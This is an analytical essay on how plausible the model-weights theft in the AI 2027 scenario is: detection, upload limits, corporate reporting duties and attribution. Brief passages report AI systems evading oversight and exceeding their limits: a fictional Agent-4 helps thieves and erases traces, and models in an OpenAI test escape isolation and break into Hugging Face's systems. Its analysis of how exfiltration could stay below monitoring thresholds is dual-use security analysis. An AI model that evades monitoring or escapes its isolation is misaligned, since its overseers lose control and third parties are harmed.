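In AI 2027, China steals both the model weights and the algorithmic secrets, but the weights become worth a major operation only when the model can do much of the research itself. Stealing them also saves DeepCent from training an equivalent model on chips it badly needs for other work. This explains why a government would want both, but because China also has the secrets, stealing Agent-2's weights helps it less than it would if China had done no other spying.

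Distillation is another alternative, and Anthropic has accused several Chinese companies of using it on Claude in 2026. A critic of *AI 2027* argued that it was naive to expect China to obtain OpenBrain's models only once or twice when it could use distillation and other indirect methods. A researcher who had commented on a draft of the scenario partly agreed, saying that the security forecast overlooks how much a rival could copy of what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later training based on scores on tasks. Imitators could gain a great deal if that stage provides most of a future model's value, but much less if most of the value comes from the initial training on text. The researcher expected a moderate effect overall, partly because OpenBrain manages to protect its secrets by December 2027, which is probably harder than preventing distillation.

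Distillation also requires access to the model's outputs, and OpenBrain does not release Agent-2. Real companies hold back models too. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic does not plan to release "Model 2", an internal system that appears to be more powerful than Mythos. A rival can't send an unreleased model millions of questions, so stealing the weights may be the only way to get most of its abilities.

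Restricted access can still fail. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors exploited a flaw to use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. They had access to Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos, for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, which it could not have done if the contractors had taken the weights.

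### One theft or several

In the scenario, China steals Agent-2 but not Agent-3 or Agent-4. One of the scenario's writers has said that further thefts were very plausible and that the choice was a toss-up. The writers settled on a single theft for two main reasons. They thought OpenBrain and the government could quickly and cheaply make another theft much harder and slower. They also thought that China, only two or three months behind during 2027, would gain too little from another theft to justify the extra cost.

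By August in *AI 2027*, the argument that another theft would not be worth attempting is weak, because it looks like a small step to a government considering a war over chips. DeepCent's multiplier is 10 and OpenBrain's is 25, and the Chinese leaders expect the gap to grow. The more cautious among them suggest trying harder to steal the weights again, while the hawks want to act against Taiwan.

Better security is a stronger reason why China might not steal again. With OpenBrain's new limits on outgoing data, another theft would take months, and the race is so fast that China has time for only a few operations that long. But the researcher who commented on the draft has become less confident in upload limits, because developers are moving towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning, and thieves may be able to compress the files. Dean expects the leading model to shrink from ten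 terabytes in April 2027 to five in December. The researcher's best guess is that China would steal from OpenBrain again and probably get a full set of weights, though a single theft remains plausible.

Repeated thefts would make China's gain larger and longer-lasting, since each new copy would replace one that was losing value. They would also make it harder to treat any one theft as the trigger for American escalation, because Washington might learn of only the second or third, after China had caught up. The argument that China would steal only once depends on OpenBrain discovering the theft, since otherwise it would have no particular reason to close its connections.

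## Whether the company would notice

A company has detected a theft once its staff know that someone has copied the weights. A warning that nobody follows up doesn't count, nor does a general suspicion of spying. Staff can learn of the theft from an alarm while it is happening, from traces that investigators find weeks or months later, or from the stolen model turning up in use, such as in a rival's product that behaves suspiciously like the original.

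The company has a chance to stop the theft only if an alarm goes off while it is happening. Forensic evidence found later can still show how the thieves got in, so the company can close that route before they return. By the time the model turns up in use, the thieves have already benefited from it. If they use the model only for their own research, as DeepCent does, there may be no product to examine. If there is a product, someone still has to test whether its model is a copy.

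### What defenders watch

Weights are easier to watch than most secrets because the file is so large. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* contrasts them with emails and source code, which take up little space. A company might be able to cap the total data its servers send out, so that even a thief in full control of those servers could not get the weights out quickly. The cap is relatively simple to enforce and need not interfere much with normal business, since a model's answers are short text. Anthropic has adopted upload limits for this reason, according to Rinberg.

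The cap can't be lower than the amount of data the company has to send its customers. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* roughly estimates that OpenAI produces about one terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about the same size. A thief who used the whole allowance would therefore need only a day, but this would shut customers out, and someone would surely notice a 24-hour outage. To avoid that, the thief would have to use only the spare capacity that the company keeps for busy periods. If that were a tenth of the total, the theft would take ten days, and the company would have to rely on monitoring to detect it in that time.

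Defenders also watch where the data goes. Customers receive many small pieces of text, so a server that holds weights should rarely send a large volume of data to an unfamiliar address. But companies also move weights for good reasons, such as training one model in several data centres or starting to serve it from a new one. An unusual transfer may well be innocent, so somebody has to look into it.

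*AI 2027* gives the job of noticing the theft to an AI, which is realistic. Chris Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Meserole (2026) said that the volume of security alerts can overwhelm defenders and that AI agents can help by spotting suspicious patterns and ranking the threats. He gave no figures for how often these agents catch a foreign intelligence service.

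### The February alarm

The alarm in the main story of *AI 2027* is hard to reconcile with its technical box, where the thieves fool or disable the live monitoring. The alarm falls within the month that Dean's forecast allows for the US government to find out, but at the earliest possible point. His forecast also leaves room for investigators to reconstruct the theft afterwards, as they would have to if the live monitoring had failed.

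The box describes the theft as "non-covert", yet the thieves take care to avoid a visible spike in traffic. They probably need to stay hidden only for the two hours of copying, and don't mind what OpenBrain discovers the next day.

In *AI 2027*, the stolen file is about three terabytes and leaves the data centre in just under two hours, an average of about 0.4 gigabytes per second. The scenario assumes that the data centre's connections can carry around 100 gigabytes per second, so the theft uses less than half a percent of their capacity. Ordinary traffic probably varies by more than that from one minute to the next, so someone who watched only the total would see nothing odd.

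A bigger file or a faster transfer would use a larger share of the capacity. Dean puts the leading model at eight terabytes in December 2026, and sending that much in two hours would use slightly over 1% of the capacity. Sending three terabytes in two minutes would use a quarter of it.

The theft is hard to see mainly because OpenBrain has fast connections. OpenAI's estimated output of one terabyte of text a day averages only 12 megabytes per second, and the fictional data centre could send out more than 8,000 times as much. Pictures, video and training across several sites need more capacity than text, but OpenBrain has not released Agent-2 to the public, so the servers that run it send nothing to customers. If those servers normally sent out 12 megabytes per second, the theft would raise their traffic about 36-fold. An alarm on the same morning is plausible if OpenBrain monitors those servers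 separately, but much less plausible if it monitors only the site as a whole.

Once OpenBrain has closed most of its fast connections, stealing the ten-terabyte Agent-3 would take more than three months, at a rate of at most 1.3 megabytes per second. Three months is about 1,080 times as long as two hours. The larger file accounts for a factor of 3.3, and the slower connections for the remaining factor of about 320.

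The longer theft gives defenders many more chances to notice it. If they had a 1% chance on any given day, they would have a 60% chance over 90 days. That figure is optimistic because it assumes the days are independent, and a monitoring system that misses the transfer on Monday may miss it on Tuesday for the same reason. If thieves could compress the file to a tenth of its size, they would need nine days, and the defenders' chance of noticing would fall to about 9%.

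### How long real intrusions stay hidden

Google's security firm Mandiant investigates break-ins at companies around the world and publishes yearly figures on "dwell time", the number of days an intruder is in a network before anyone notices. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days for the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities.

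The gap between 14 and 122 days exists because criminals who want a ransom have to reveal themselves to collect it, while spies have good reason to stay hidden. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise in the overall median to intruders staying hidden for longer, often on equipment that standard monitoring does not cover. Intruders using one type of malware stayed for nearly 400 days. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so investigators of a longer intrusion may never learn how the intruders got in or how much they took.

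These figures make the forecast of discovery within a month look optimistic. OpenBrain's new limits would make the theft take three months, which is still shorter than the median espionage case.

But dwell time covers the intruder's whole stay, and the theft may take up only the last few hours of it. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies have been inside OpenBrain for years by February 2027, and the plot depends on how soon the company notices the copying. A large transfer could expose a long intrusion that had gone unnoticed until then. Mandiant's cases also come from more than 16 industries, and probably few of those companies guarded any single file as closely as an AI company guards its weights. However, the figures leave out undiscovered intrusions, so the true median for espionage must be longer than 122 days.

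According to Kutscher, the victim found the first evidence itself in 52% of the 2025 cases, up from 43% in 2024. In the rest, the first sign came from outside. A scenario in which the company's own system raises the alarm therefore matches about half of the cases that are discovered at all.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Google took 19 months to discover a well-documented theft of its AI secrets by Linwei Ding, an engineer who worked on software for the data centres where it trains its models. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. Google monitored and logged certain data transfers throughout, and both software and human analysts regularly checked its access records for signs of malicious activity. But those records showed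 Ding at his American office on days when he was in China.

On 2 December 2023 Ding uploaded more files, and this time Google noticed within six days. He told an investigator that he had wanted evidence of his own work and had no intention of leaving. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but did not mention the 500 earlier files. He resigned less than three weeks later. Google did not find the earlier uploads until around 29 December. It had learned that Ding had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of his own Chinese AI company, and it then reviewed his past network activity.

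Google's alarm worked, but Google did not pursue it further because a trusted employee gave a plausible explanation. Google discovered the theft through what Ding did with his knowledge, much as a suspicious product might alert a company to the theft of its weights. If he had been less public about his new company, Google might have found out later or not at all.

A grand jury indicted Ding on 5 March 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that on 29 January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, after hearing evidence that he took more than 2,000 pages. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s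 conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stand, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the State Department has since sanctioned his business network. The case is therefore a proven insider theft, though nobody has proved that he was working for a state.

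The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If Google missed such a clumsy operation for so long, a professional intelligence service could presumably take similar material unnoticed.

Ding's theft doesn't show that a professional service could take weights as quietly. The two thousand pages he took are a tiny amount of data compared with three terabytes of weights, and no limit on outgoing volume would have stopped him. A company can also keep its weights on a few guarded servers, as RAND points out. Ding's case is a better guide to what happens after an alarm. The thieves in *AI 2027* also use an insider's access, and a transfer made in the name of someone who is allowed to move weights might get the same benefit of the doubt that Ding got in December.

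### When speed is worth being caught

A state that wants the weights can steal them overtly, moving fast and accepting that it will probably attract attention, or covertly, moving slowly to try to stay hidden. Even an overt theft may go unnoticed if the defenders are monitoring the wrong thing.

A calculation shows when overt and covert theft each make sense. Suppose a copy of the newest model is worth 100 points to the thief. The overt theft takes two hours, succeeds 80% of the time and always alerts the owner, who then makes any further theft impossible. Its expected value is 80 points. The covert theft takes three months, and the owner has a 40% chance of discovering it before it is complete, in which case the thief gets nothing and can't try again. Otherwise nobody notices and the thief can start on the next model, but every copy is three months old when it arrives.

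These probabilities are invented, but OpenBrain's research multipliers in *AI 2027* give some idea of how much value a model loses in three months. By that measure, a copy of the best system from March 2027 would be worth 40% as much as the best one in June, and a copy of June's best system would be worth 20% as much as the best one in September. The table uses 30% for fast progress and, for comparison, 90% for slow progress.

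| Thief's plan | Expected value with slow progress | Expected value with fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| One overt theft | 80 | 80 |
| One covert attempt | 54 | 18 |
| Up to two covert attempts | 86 | 29 |
| Up to four covert attempts, taking a year | 118 | 39 |

Covert attempts are together worth more than the overt theft by the second attempt if progress is slow, but never if progress is fast, because even an endless series of them would be worth only 45 points. This assumes that a second copy is worth as much as the first. If later copies partly duplicate earlier ones, the overt theft compares more favorably in both cases.

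Fear of retaliation makes secrecy more attractive, though perhaps less than one would expect, because covert theft can also be discovered. The chance of discovery over four attempts is 87%. A government that only wanted to postpone a confrontation might still prefer covert theft, even though it is slower.

The Chinese planners in *AI 2027* expect rapid progress and early discovery, so an overt theft makes sense for them. Their beliefs fit 2026 less well. By August, AI had not yet doubled the speed of Anthropic's research, and a stolen copy that arrived three months late would have kept far more of its value than one equally late in the scenario's summer of 2027. If AI research accelerates as the scenario predicts, the argument for stealing the weights quickly will get stronger.

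Secrecy has other advantages for the thief that the calculation leaves out. If the owner knows about the theft, it can use its own copy of the model to find and repair the software flaws that the thief might exploit. Otherwise it will keep overestimating its lead, and may agree to a pause that it would have rejected. Real espionage groups also tend to choose secrecy. According to Kutscher, they "optimized for extreme persistence" in 2025. But many of them want years of access to a network, so their preference may not apply to the theft of a file that loses most of its value in three months.

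### Whether the plot needs an alarm

Scenario writers may choose an overt theft partly because the White House would not respond to a theft that nobody notices. But *AI 2027* also explains, months before the theft, why China expects to be caught, and its reasoning holds up at the speed of progress it assumes. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, a theft that OpenBrain never notices still changes the course of the race.

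The scenario gives weaker support for the timing of the alarm than for the choice of an overt theft. The planners' reasoning doesn't require OpenBrain to discover the theft the same morning. They expect the company to notice and tighten its security, which it could also do several weeks later. The technical box, which has the most detailed account of the theft, includes a way for the thieves to get past the live monitoring. The alarm appears only in the main story, where it lets the theft, the call to the White House and the retaliation all happen in the chapter headed "February 2027".

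A later discovery would change the rest of the scenario. If OpenBrain had taken 122 days to discover the theft, Mandiant's median for a whole espionage case, it would have found out in June. By then DeepCent would have been running Agent-2 efficiently for about three months, and OpenBrain would have had a newer model that made research more than three times as fast as Agent-2 had at first. The President would have been deciding whether to attack China over the theft of a model that OpenBrain had already replaced.

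## Whether the government would be told

When a company discovers a theft, its leaders still have to decide whether to tell the government. In *AI 2027*, they call the White House the same morning, which is plausible for a company that has a defence contract and has just briefed the government about the stolen model. Companies have responded differently to real thefts of AI secrets. Google found Linwei Ding's earlier uploads around 29 December 2023, and FBI agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, so Google had presumably contacted them within days. OpenAI did not report a breach earlier in 2023 to law enforcement.

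### OpenAI's breach of 2023

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff at an all-hands meeting that April and also informed the board, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). The public did not learn of the breach until July 2024, when the *New York Times* reported it, citing two people familiar with it.

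According to The Star's reprint of that report, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), the executives kept the breach from the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also saw no danger to national security, because they thought the hacker was a private individual with no known links to a foreign state. They did not inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

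OpenAI's executives therefore judged who was responsible before deciding whether the government needed to know. They may have been right about the hacker, but the FBI was better placed to look for ties that the company couldn't see. Some employees worried that China could steal the company's technology in the same way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote *Situational Awareness*, sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in 2024 and denies that his security concerns were the reason.

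The OpenAI breach is weaker evidence about a theft of weights in 2027 because the stakes have risen. In June 2024, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said that its latest model would "probably not" do great harm in someone else's hands. It would be hard to say that about Mythos. Executives also could not give OpenAI's reason for staying quiet if the signs of a state operation were as clear as they are in *AI 2027*. The breach is a better guide to an ambiguous theft, where a company sees a strange transfer, suspects a criminal or a disgruntled employee, and deals with it privately.

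### Duties to report a theft

Five sets of rules might require a company to report stolen weights. The last column of the table covers the morning after the theft in *AI 2027*, when China has the weights but has not yet hurt anyone with them.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Does it cover a theft that has harmed nobody? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | No |
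| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe an incident occurred | No |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The European Commission's AI Office | Five days | Yes, for companies that signed the code |
| CIRCIA, a federal law on critical infrastructure | The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA | 72 hours, once a final rule is in effect | Probably, under the rule CISA proposed in 2024 |
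| Item 1.05 of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Form 8-K | Investors, through a public filing | Four business days after the company judges the incident material | Yes, if the company is listed and the theft is material |

California's law requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these include the theft of a leading model's weights only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury". Developers must alert the authorities within 24 hours if a critical safety incident puts lives in imminent danger. A theft that threatens lives but has not yet hurt anyone does not clearly trigger that deadline, because it may not count as a critical safety incident.

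If human spies copied a model's weights, the theft would not count as a catastrophe under SB 53, however valuable the weights were. A loss of more than a billion dollars' worth of property can count, and the property can be intangible, but the model itself must cause the loss, for example by carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision.

However, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its monitoring if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, even if no one is hurt. In the AI Futures Project's second scenario, Agent-4 helps the thieves in the October theft and removes the traces, so OpenBrain would probably have to report that theft if it ever found out. It would not have to report the February theft, which human spies carry out.

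New York nearly adopted a broader rule. An earlier version of the RAISE Act covered events that showed an increased risk of critical harm, including the compromise of model weights, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, brought key definitions into line with California's, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That version, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same injury condition and applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, which might exclude an unreleased model kept elsewhere. The maximum penalty for a first failure to report is $1 million, less than Anthropic spent on computing in an average half hour in the second quarter of 2026.

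Even if a theft met these conditions, the states might not tell the federal government. Officials in California and New York are allowed to forward reports to it, but they don't have to. The laws also require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that promised in its framework to report any theft of weights would break the law if it didn't.

The EU code, published in July 2025, is much closer to what the plot needs. It lists the theft of weights as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories must report within five days even if no one is injured. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. But the report goes to Brussels, and the underlying EU law mainly concerns models that companies offer in Europe, so it might not cover an internal model like Agent-2.

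The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) would send the report to the federal government. Under CISA's proposed rule, companies in critical sectors would have to report any substantial loss of confidentiality, which would surely include the theft of model weights. The rule would cover most large information technology companies, probably including the leading AI laboratories. But the act creates no duty to report until a final rule takes effect. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for that rule and moved its target to May 2026, and the details depend on the final wording.

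Contracts can also require companies to report thefts. Standard Pentagon terms give contractors 72 hours to report a cyber incident that affects protected defence information. A theft from servers used only for commercial research might not be covered, so the terms the President adds to OpenBrain's contract just before the theft in *AI 2027* matter.

### What a listed company must tell investors

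Anthropic has been publicly listed since November 2026, as Constantin reports, so the SEC's disclosure rule now applies to it. The rule gives a company four business days to describe the nature, scope, timing and likely impact of a material cyber incident, and the SEC expects the company to assess materiality promptly, according to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

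Executives would have a weak argument against disclosing the theft of a leading model's weights. They could argue that the theft is not material because the company still has its model, its customers notice nothing, and a newer model will replace the stolen one within months. But investors value an AI company largely for models that competitors can't match, and they would want to know that a foreign government had a copy of the best one.

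Companies can delay somewhat, because the four days start when they decide the incident is material, not when they discover it. A company can also file voluntarily and call the incident immaterial for now, as Upbound Group did in 2026, according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide to such filings. The same guide describes how River Financial Corp disclosed an incident under Item 1.05 on 25 June and amended its account three times in the next five weeks. An AI company that is still investigating might also know little at first.

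The rule's future is uncertain. Five financial trade associations asked the SEC in April to repeal it (Gharia, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*, 2026). But lawyers expected the SEC to keep scrutinising how companies handle cybersecurity (Bloomberg Government, *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins’ SEC*, 2026), so a listed company that hides a theft still risks legal trouble.

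The rule also gives companies a reason to tell the government before they tell the public. The Attorney General can postpone a filing that would endanger national security, an exemption that *SEC cybersecurity disclosure rules 2026 update* also mentions. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and extensions can bring the total to 120. A company that wants a delay has to report the theft quickly to the Justice Department, normally through the FBI.

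This complicates the plot of *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain is presumably a listed company, since its shares help to drive the stock market up in 2026. Suppose OpenBrain discovered the theft on Monday 1 February 2027 and judged it material two days later. It would have to tell investors by Tuesday 9 February, and Beijing would read the filing too. The President could keep the theft secret for longer only if the Attorney General delayed the filing, and the usual limit of 120 days would run out in June. The government could therefore respond in secret, but not for long. Once the theft was public, the President would probably face pressure to say who was responsible and how he planned to respond.

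### Reasons to call and reasons to wait

A company that has lost its best model to a foreign state needs help, and the government can provide at least some of it. The company can't search Chinese networks for the stolen weights or find out which of its employees a foreign agency has threatened, and it may not be able to keep the same attackers from returning.

AI companies also have contacts in the government's security agencies. According to Constantin, OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, who used to run the National Security Agency. Anthropic has a national security advisory council whose members include a former deputy director of the CIA. People with these careers would find it hard to justify hiding a foreign intelligence operation from their former colleagues. However, OpenAI's board included a former CIA officer,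 Will Hurd, in April 2023, and the company still did not report its breach to the FBI.

Many developers already share information with the government voluntarily, including through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the US AI Safety Institute). Meserole told Congress that companies need clearer guidance on how agencies will treat sensitive information they volunteer, including when it could become public. Until companies have that guidance, their lawyers can reasonably advise them to wait before volunteering information.

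A company's strongest reason to delay telling the government is probably uncertainty. An alert might come from a misconfigured backup, and executives who call the White House over a false alarm will be slower to call next time. They will want to know what was taken and whether the copy is complete. In *AI 2027* the signs of theft are so clear that nobody has to decide whether to wait. In a real case the investigation could take weeks, and continuing to wait would seem reasonable throughout.

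Executives may also fear how the government would respond to a reported theft. During a standoff between Anthropic and the Trump administration in June 2026, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that reactive regulation has a "chilling effect" on research, and that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model. A company could be reluctant to report a theft for the same reason, because officials might then come into its offices and slow its work while competitors carried on.

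The share price could also affect whether an AI developer tells the government. Anthropic's leaders are less exposed to angry shareholders than most. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the vote on most matters, and a trust with expertise in areas such as national security can choose most of the board. But a lower share price would still make it more expensive to raise money for chips.

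A public announcement would harm the company much more than a private call to the FBI. Suppose that an announcement would do 10 points of damage, a private call 4, and hiding the theft and being found out 30. Silence then does less damage on average than an announcement if the chance of exposure is below one in three, but less than a private call only if the chance is below about one in seven. The points are invented, but a company could hardly count on a chance that low, because dozens of employees would know about the theft, SB 53 provides for employees to report dangers to the state, and American intelligence agencies might find the model in China.

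OpenAI's secret lasted about 15 months even though executives had told the whole staff, so exposure can be slow. The company has since been open about a different kind of failure. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, describes how OpenAI's own models escaped their isolation during a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It also urges governments to require developers to secure their systems. But because the incident had a victim outside OpenAI, staying silent was much harder than it would be after a theft that only the laboratory knew about.

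A leading American company would very probably tell the federal government, most likely within days, if it had clear evidence that a foreign state had stolen its best weights. *AI 2027* is realistic in having the company report the theft, although the same-morning call it depicts is faster than any current rule requires. If the evidence were ambiguous, a delay of weeks would be unsurprising, and the company might convince itself it had nothing to report.

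### When the government knows first

The government may learn of a theft even if the company doesn't report it. Outsiders provided the first evidence in almost half of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, and sometimes the outsider is a federal agency. In 2013 federal agents told more than 3,000 American companies that hackers had broken into their systems, according to a 2014 *Washington Post* report.

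A warning doesn't always reach an organization's leaders. In September 2015, an FBI agent called the Democratic National Committee to say that hackers linked to Russia had compromised at least one of its computers. According to the *New York Times*, the technician who took the call wasn't sure the caller worked for the FBI, and the committee's leaders didn't learn of the problem for nearly seven months. An AI company with former intelligence officers on its staff would presumably react faster.

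Dean forecast that the government would find out within a month but did not specify who would tell it, so his forecast allows for an American agency discovering the theft itself. If an agency found Agent-2 on a Chinese network, it would know who had the model before OpenBrain knew of the theft, and the company's reasons for silence would not keep the government from finding out. But the agency might hesitate to warn OpenBrain, because a sudden change in the company's security could reveal to China that the Americans were reading its networks. The warning itself might also reach Beijing through the several Chinese spies on OpenBrain's staff.

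The agency might also see only that Chinese AI had suddenly improved, as happens after the October theft in the second scenario. Chinese engineers could have made that progress themselves, or used stolen research secrets or distillation. To find out whether they had copied the weights, officials would probably need OpenBrain to help compare the two models and search its old records, and would have to tell the company what they suspected.

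## Whether the culprit could be identified

Officials who learn that someone has copied a model's weights must work out who did it before they can retaliate. This takes no visible effort in *AI 2027*, where the signs of a state operation are "unmistakable" and the President soon attacks DeepCent. In real cases, American officials have sometimes settled on a culprit within weeks, but they have often taken months to name one publicly.

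### Machines, people and governments

There is more than one correct answer to who stole Agent-2. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) separates attribution to a machine, to the person who operated it and to the party ultimately responsible. For a stolen model, these could be the server that received the file, the employee who sent it there and the government that gave the order. A government that knows the answer must decide whether to announce it. It can do so through a political statement, a technical report, a criminal charge or sanctions, and *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Rupp and Paulus, 2023) found that countries differ in which they prefer.

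Investigators usually become less certain as they move from identifying the machines used in an attack to identifying the government behind it. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides the work into a technical level (how the intruders got in), an operational level (what kind of attack it was and what the attackers are like) and a strategic level (who is responsible and why). Technical records can often establish how a break-in happened, but they provide little evidence of motive. Investigators may need intercepted phone calls or emails to find out who gave the order.

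*A Guide to Cyber Attribution*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published in 2018, lists the main kinds of evidence: the attackers' habits, the computers they use, their software, their apparent intent, and reports from outside sources. Attackers' carelessness often helps investigators. Rid and Buchanan describe an American indictment of five Chinese army officers whose systems stopped checking for instructions at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, in line with office hours in Shanghai. In another case, a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike traced a hacker's online name to a real person, then used the man's photo album to connect him to a Chinese army building in Shanghai.

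The 2018 guide also defines three levels of confidence. High confidence means the evidence leaves no reasonable alternative. Moderate confidence means the evidence is clear and convincing, and the case for anyone else is only circumstantial. Low confidence means more than half of the evidence points one way but there are significant gaps. The security company Sophos uses a version of the intelligence agencies' scale, and its *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language* adds that high confidence generally requires consistent reporting from several sources.

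"Unmistakable" signs would presumably mean high confidence. According to the guide, agencies can sometimes identify a culprit within hours, but the work often takes weeks or months. A judgement on the morning of the theft is therefore possible but would be unusually fast.

### From discovery to public accusation

The table shows how long the US government took to name a culprit in four well-known cases. Hackers attacked the film studio Sony Pictures and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the records of federal employees. The other two cases affected thousands of organisations. In one, hackers planted malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network software, and in the other they exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email servers. For these two, the count starts with the first public report because some victims had noticed something earlier.

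| Case | Discovery or first report | Earlier public sign of a culprit | Formal US attribution | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | 24 November 2014 | Unnamed officials blamed North Korea on 17 December | The FBI named North Korea on 19 December 2014 | 25 |
| OPM | 15 April 2015 | Unnamed officials blamed China on 4 June; the director of national intelligence called it "the leading suspect" on 25 June | None that year | – |
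| SolarWinds | 13 December 2020 | Federal agencies called the attack "likely Russian in origin" on 5 January | The White House named Russia's foreign intelligence service on 15 April 2021 | 123 |
| Microsoft Exchange | 2 March 2021 | Microsoft blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group the same day | The White House named hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security on 19 July 2021 | 139 |

If China had stolen Agent-2 on 1 February 2027 and OpenBrain had noticed at once, an accusation would have come in late February at the FBI's pace in the Sony case, or in June at the pace of the SolarWinds and Exchange cases. By June, OpenBrain had replaced Agent-2 with a much better model.

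The Sony hack is probably the least useful comparison, because the attackers wiped computers and published threats. The OPM breach is closer to weights theft, since spies copied a valuable set of files and tried to stay hidden. The US government made no formal accusation in 2015, when the breach became public, even though its most senior intelligence official had more or less said who was responsible.

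Officials were unsure for less time than these delays suggest. A new president took office between the two SolarWinds statements, and governments also take time to consult allies and prepare sanctions. President Obama reportedly raised the Russian hacking of 2016 with Vladimir Putin at a summit that September. Washington did not publicly accuse Russia until 7 October, and it offered no evidence then, according to Banks (2017), in *State Responsibility & Attribution of Cyber Intrusions*. Even after accusing Russia, Banks notes, officials still lacked specific intelligence that the Russian government had directed the hackers to pass the stolen files to WikiLeaks.

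### Evidence that could mislead

*AI 2027* calls it "unmistakable" that the operation was at the level of a nation state. That describes the attackers' skill and resources but doesn't identify China. In several plausible versions of the theft, investigators could reach the wrong conclusion or fail to trace the theft to a government.

The thieves might pay an insider through intermediaries. OpenBrain's records would show whose account they used, but *AI 2027* allows for an insider who is friendly, coerced or unwitting, and an unwitting one may know nothing. Even a willing employee may have met only a middleman who claimed to represent a competitor or another country. Investigators could then identify the machine and the person within days and get no further. Linwei Ding's case had a similar gap, since prosecutors proved that he took Google's secrets but not that he meant to help the Chinese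 government. A president needs less proof than a court, but would still want some evidence of who paid the insider.

A criminal group might steal the weights and sell them to China. This is plausible if leading laboratories are at or just below SL3, the security level that should keep out most crime syndicates. China would get the full benefit of the model without having ordered the theft. Under the usual rules of international law, a state is responsible for private hackers if it instructs, directs or controls them, and it is hard to argue that a state did so if it only bought the weights afterwards. Officials who found Agent-2 running in China might never learn whether China had stolen the weights or bought them from criminals.

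*Honing Cyber Attribution* proposes narrowing the list of suspects in advance to states with the capacity and incentive to delegate attacks to private hackers. The aim is to reduce false accusations, which can lead to "self-reinforcing animosity between governments". If Agent-2 were stolen, this method would quickly point to China, which has the chips to use the model and a strong reason to want it. But it would point to China even if another state were the thief, because the list is drawn up before anyone examines the evidence. The method is therefore a poor basis for retaliation, though it is a sensible way to choose where to look first.

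Attackers can also leave a false trail. In February 2018, hackers disrupted computers at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with software that contained clues pointing to North Korea. About two weeks later, the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had concluded that Russian military spies were responsible. The Justice Department did not charge any of them until October 2020. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, argues that such tricks may be meant less to fool intelligence services than to make the public doubt the accusation, so that governments are less willing to respond.

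Evidence might mislead OpenBrain's investigators even if nobody had planted it. In *AI 2027*, Russian spies are after the same model and routinely take research secrets from American AI companies. Investigators might find genuine traces of that spying in OpenBrain's systems and would then have to establish that the traces had nothing to do with the missing file.

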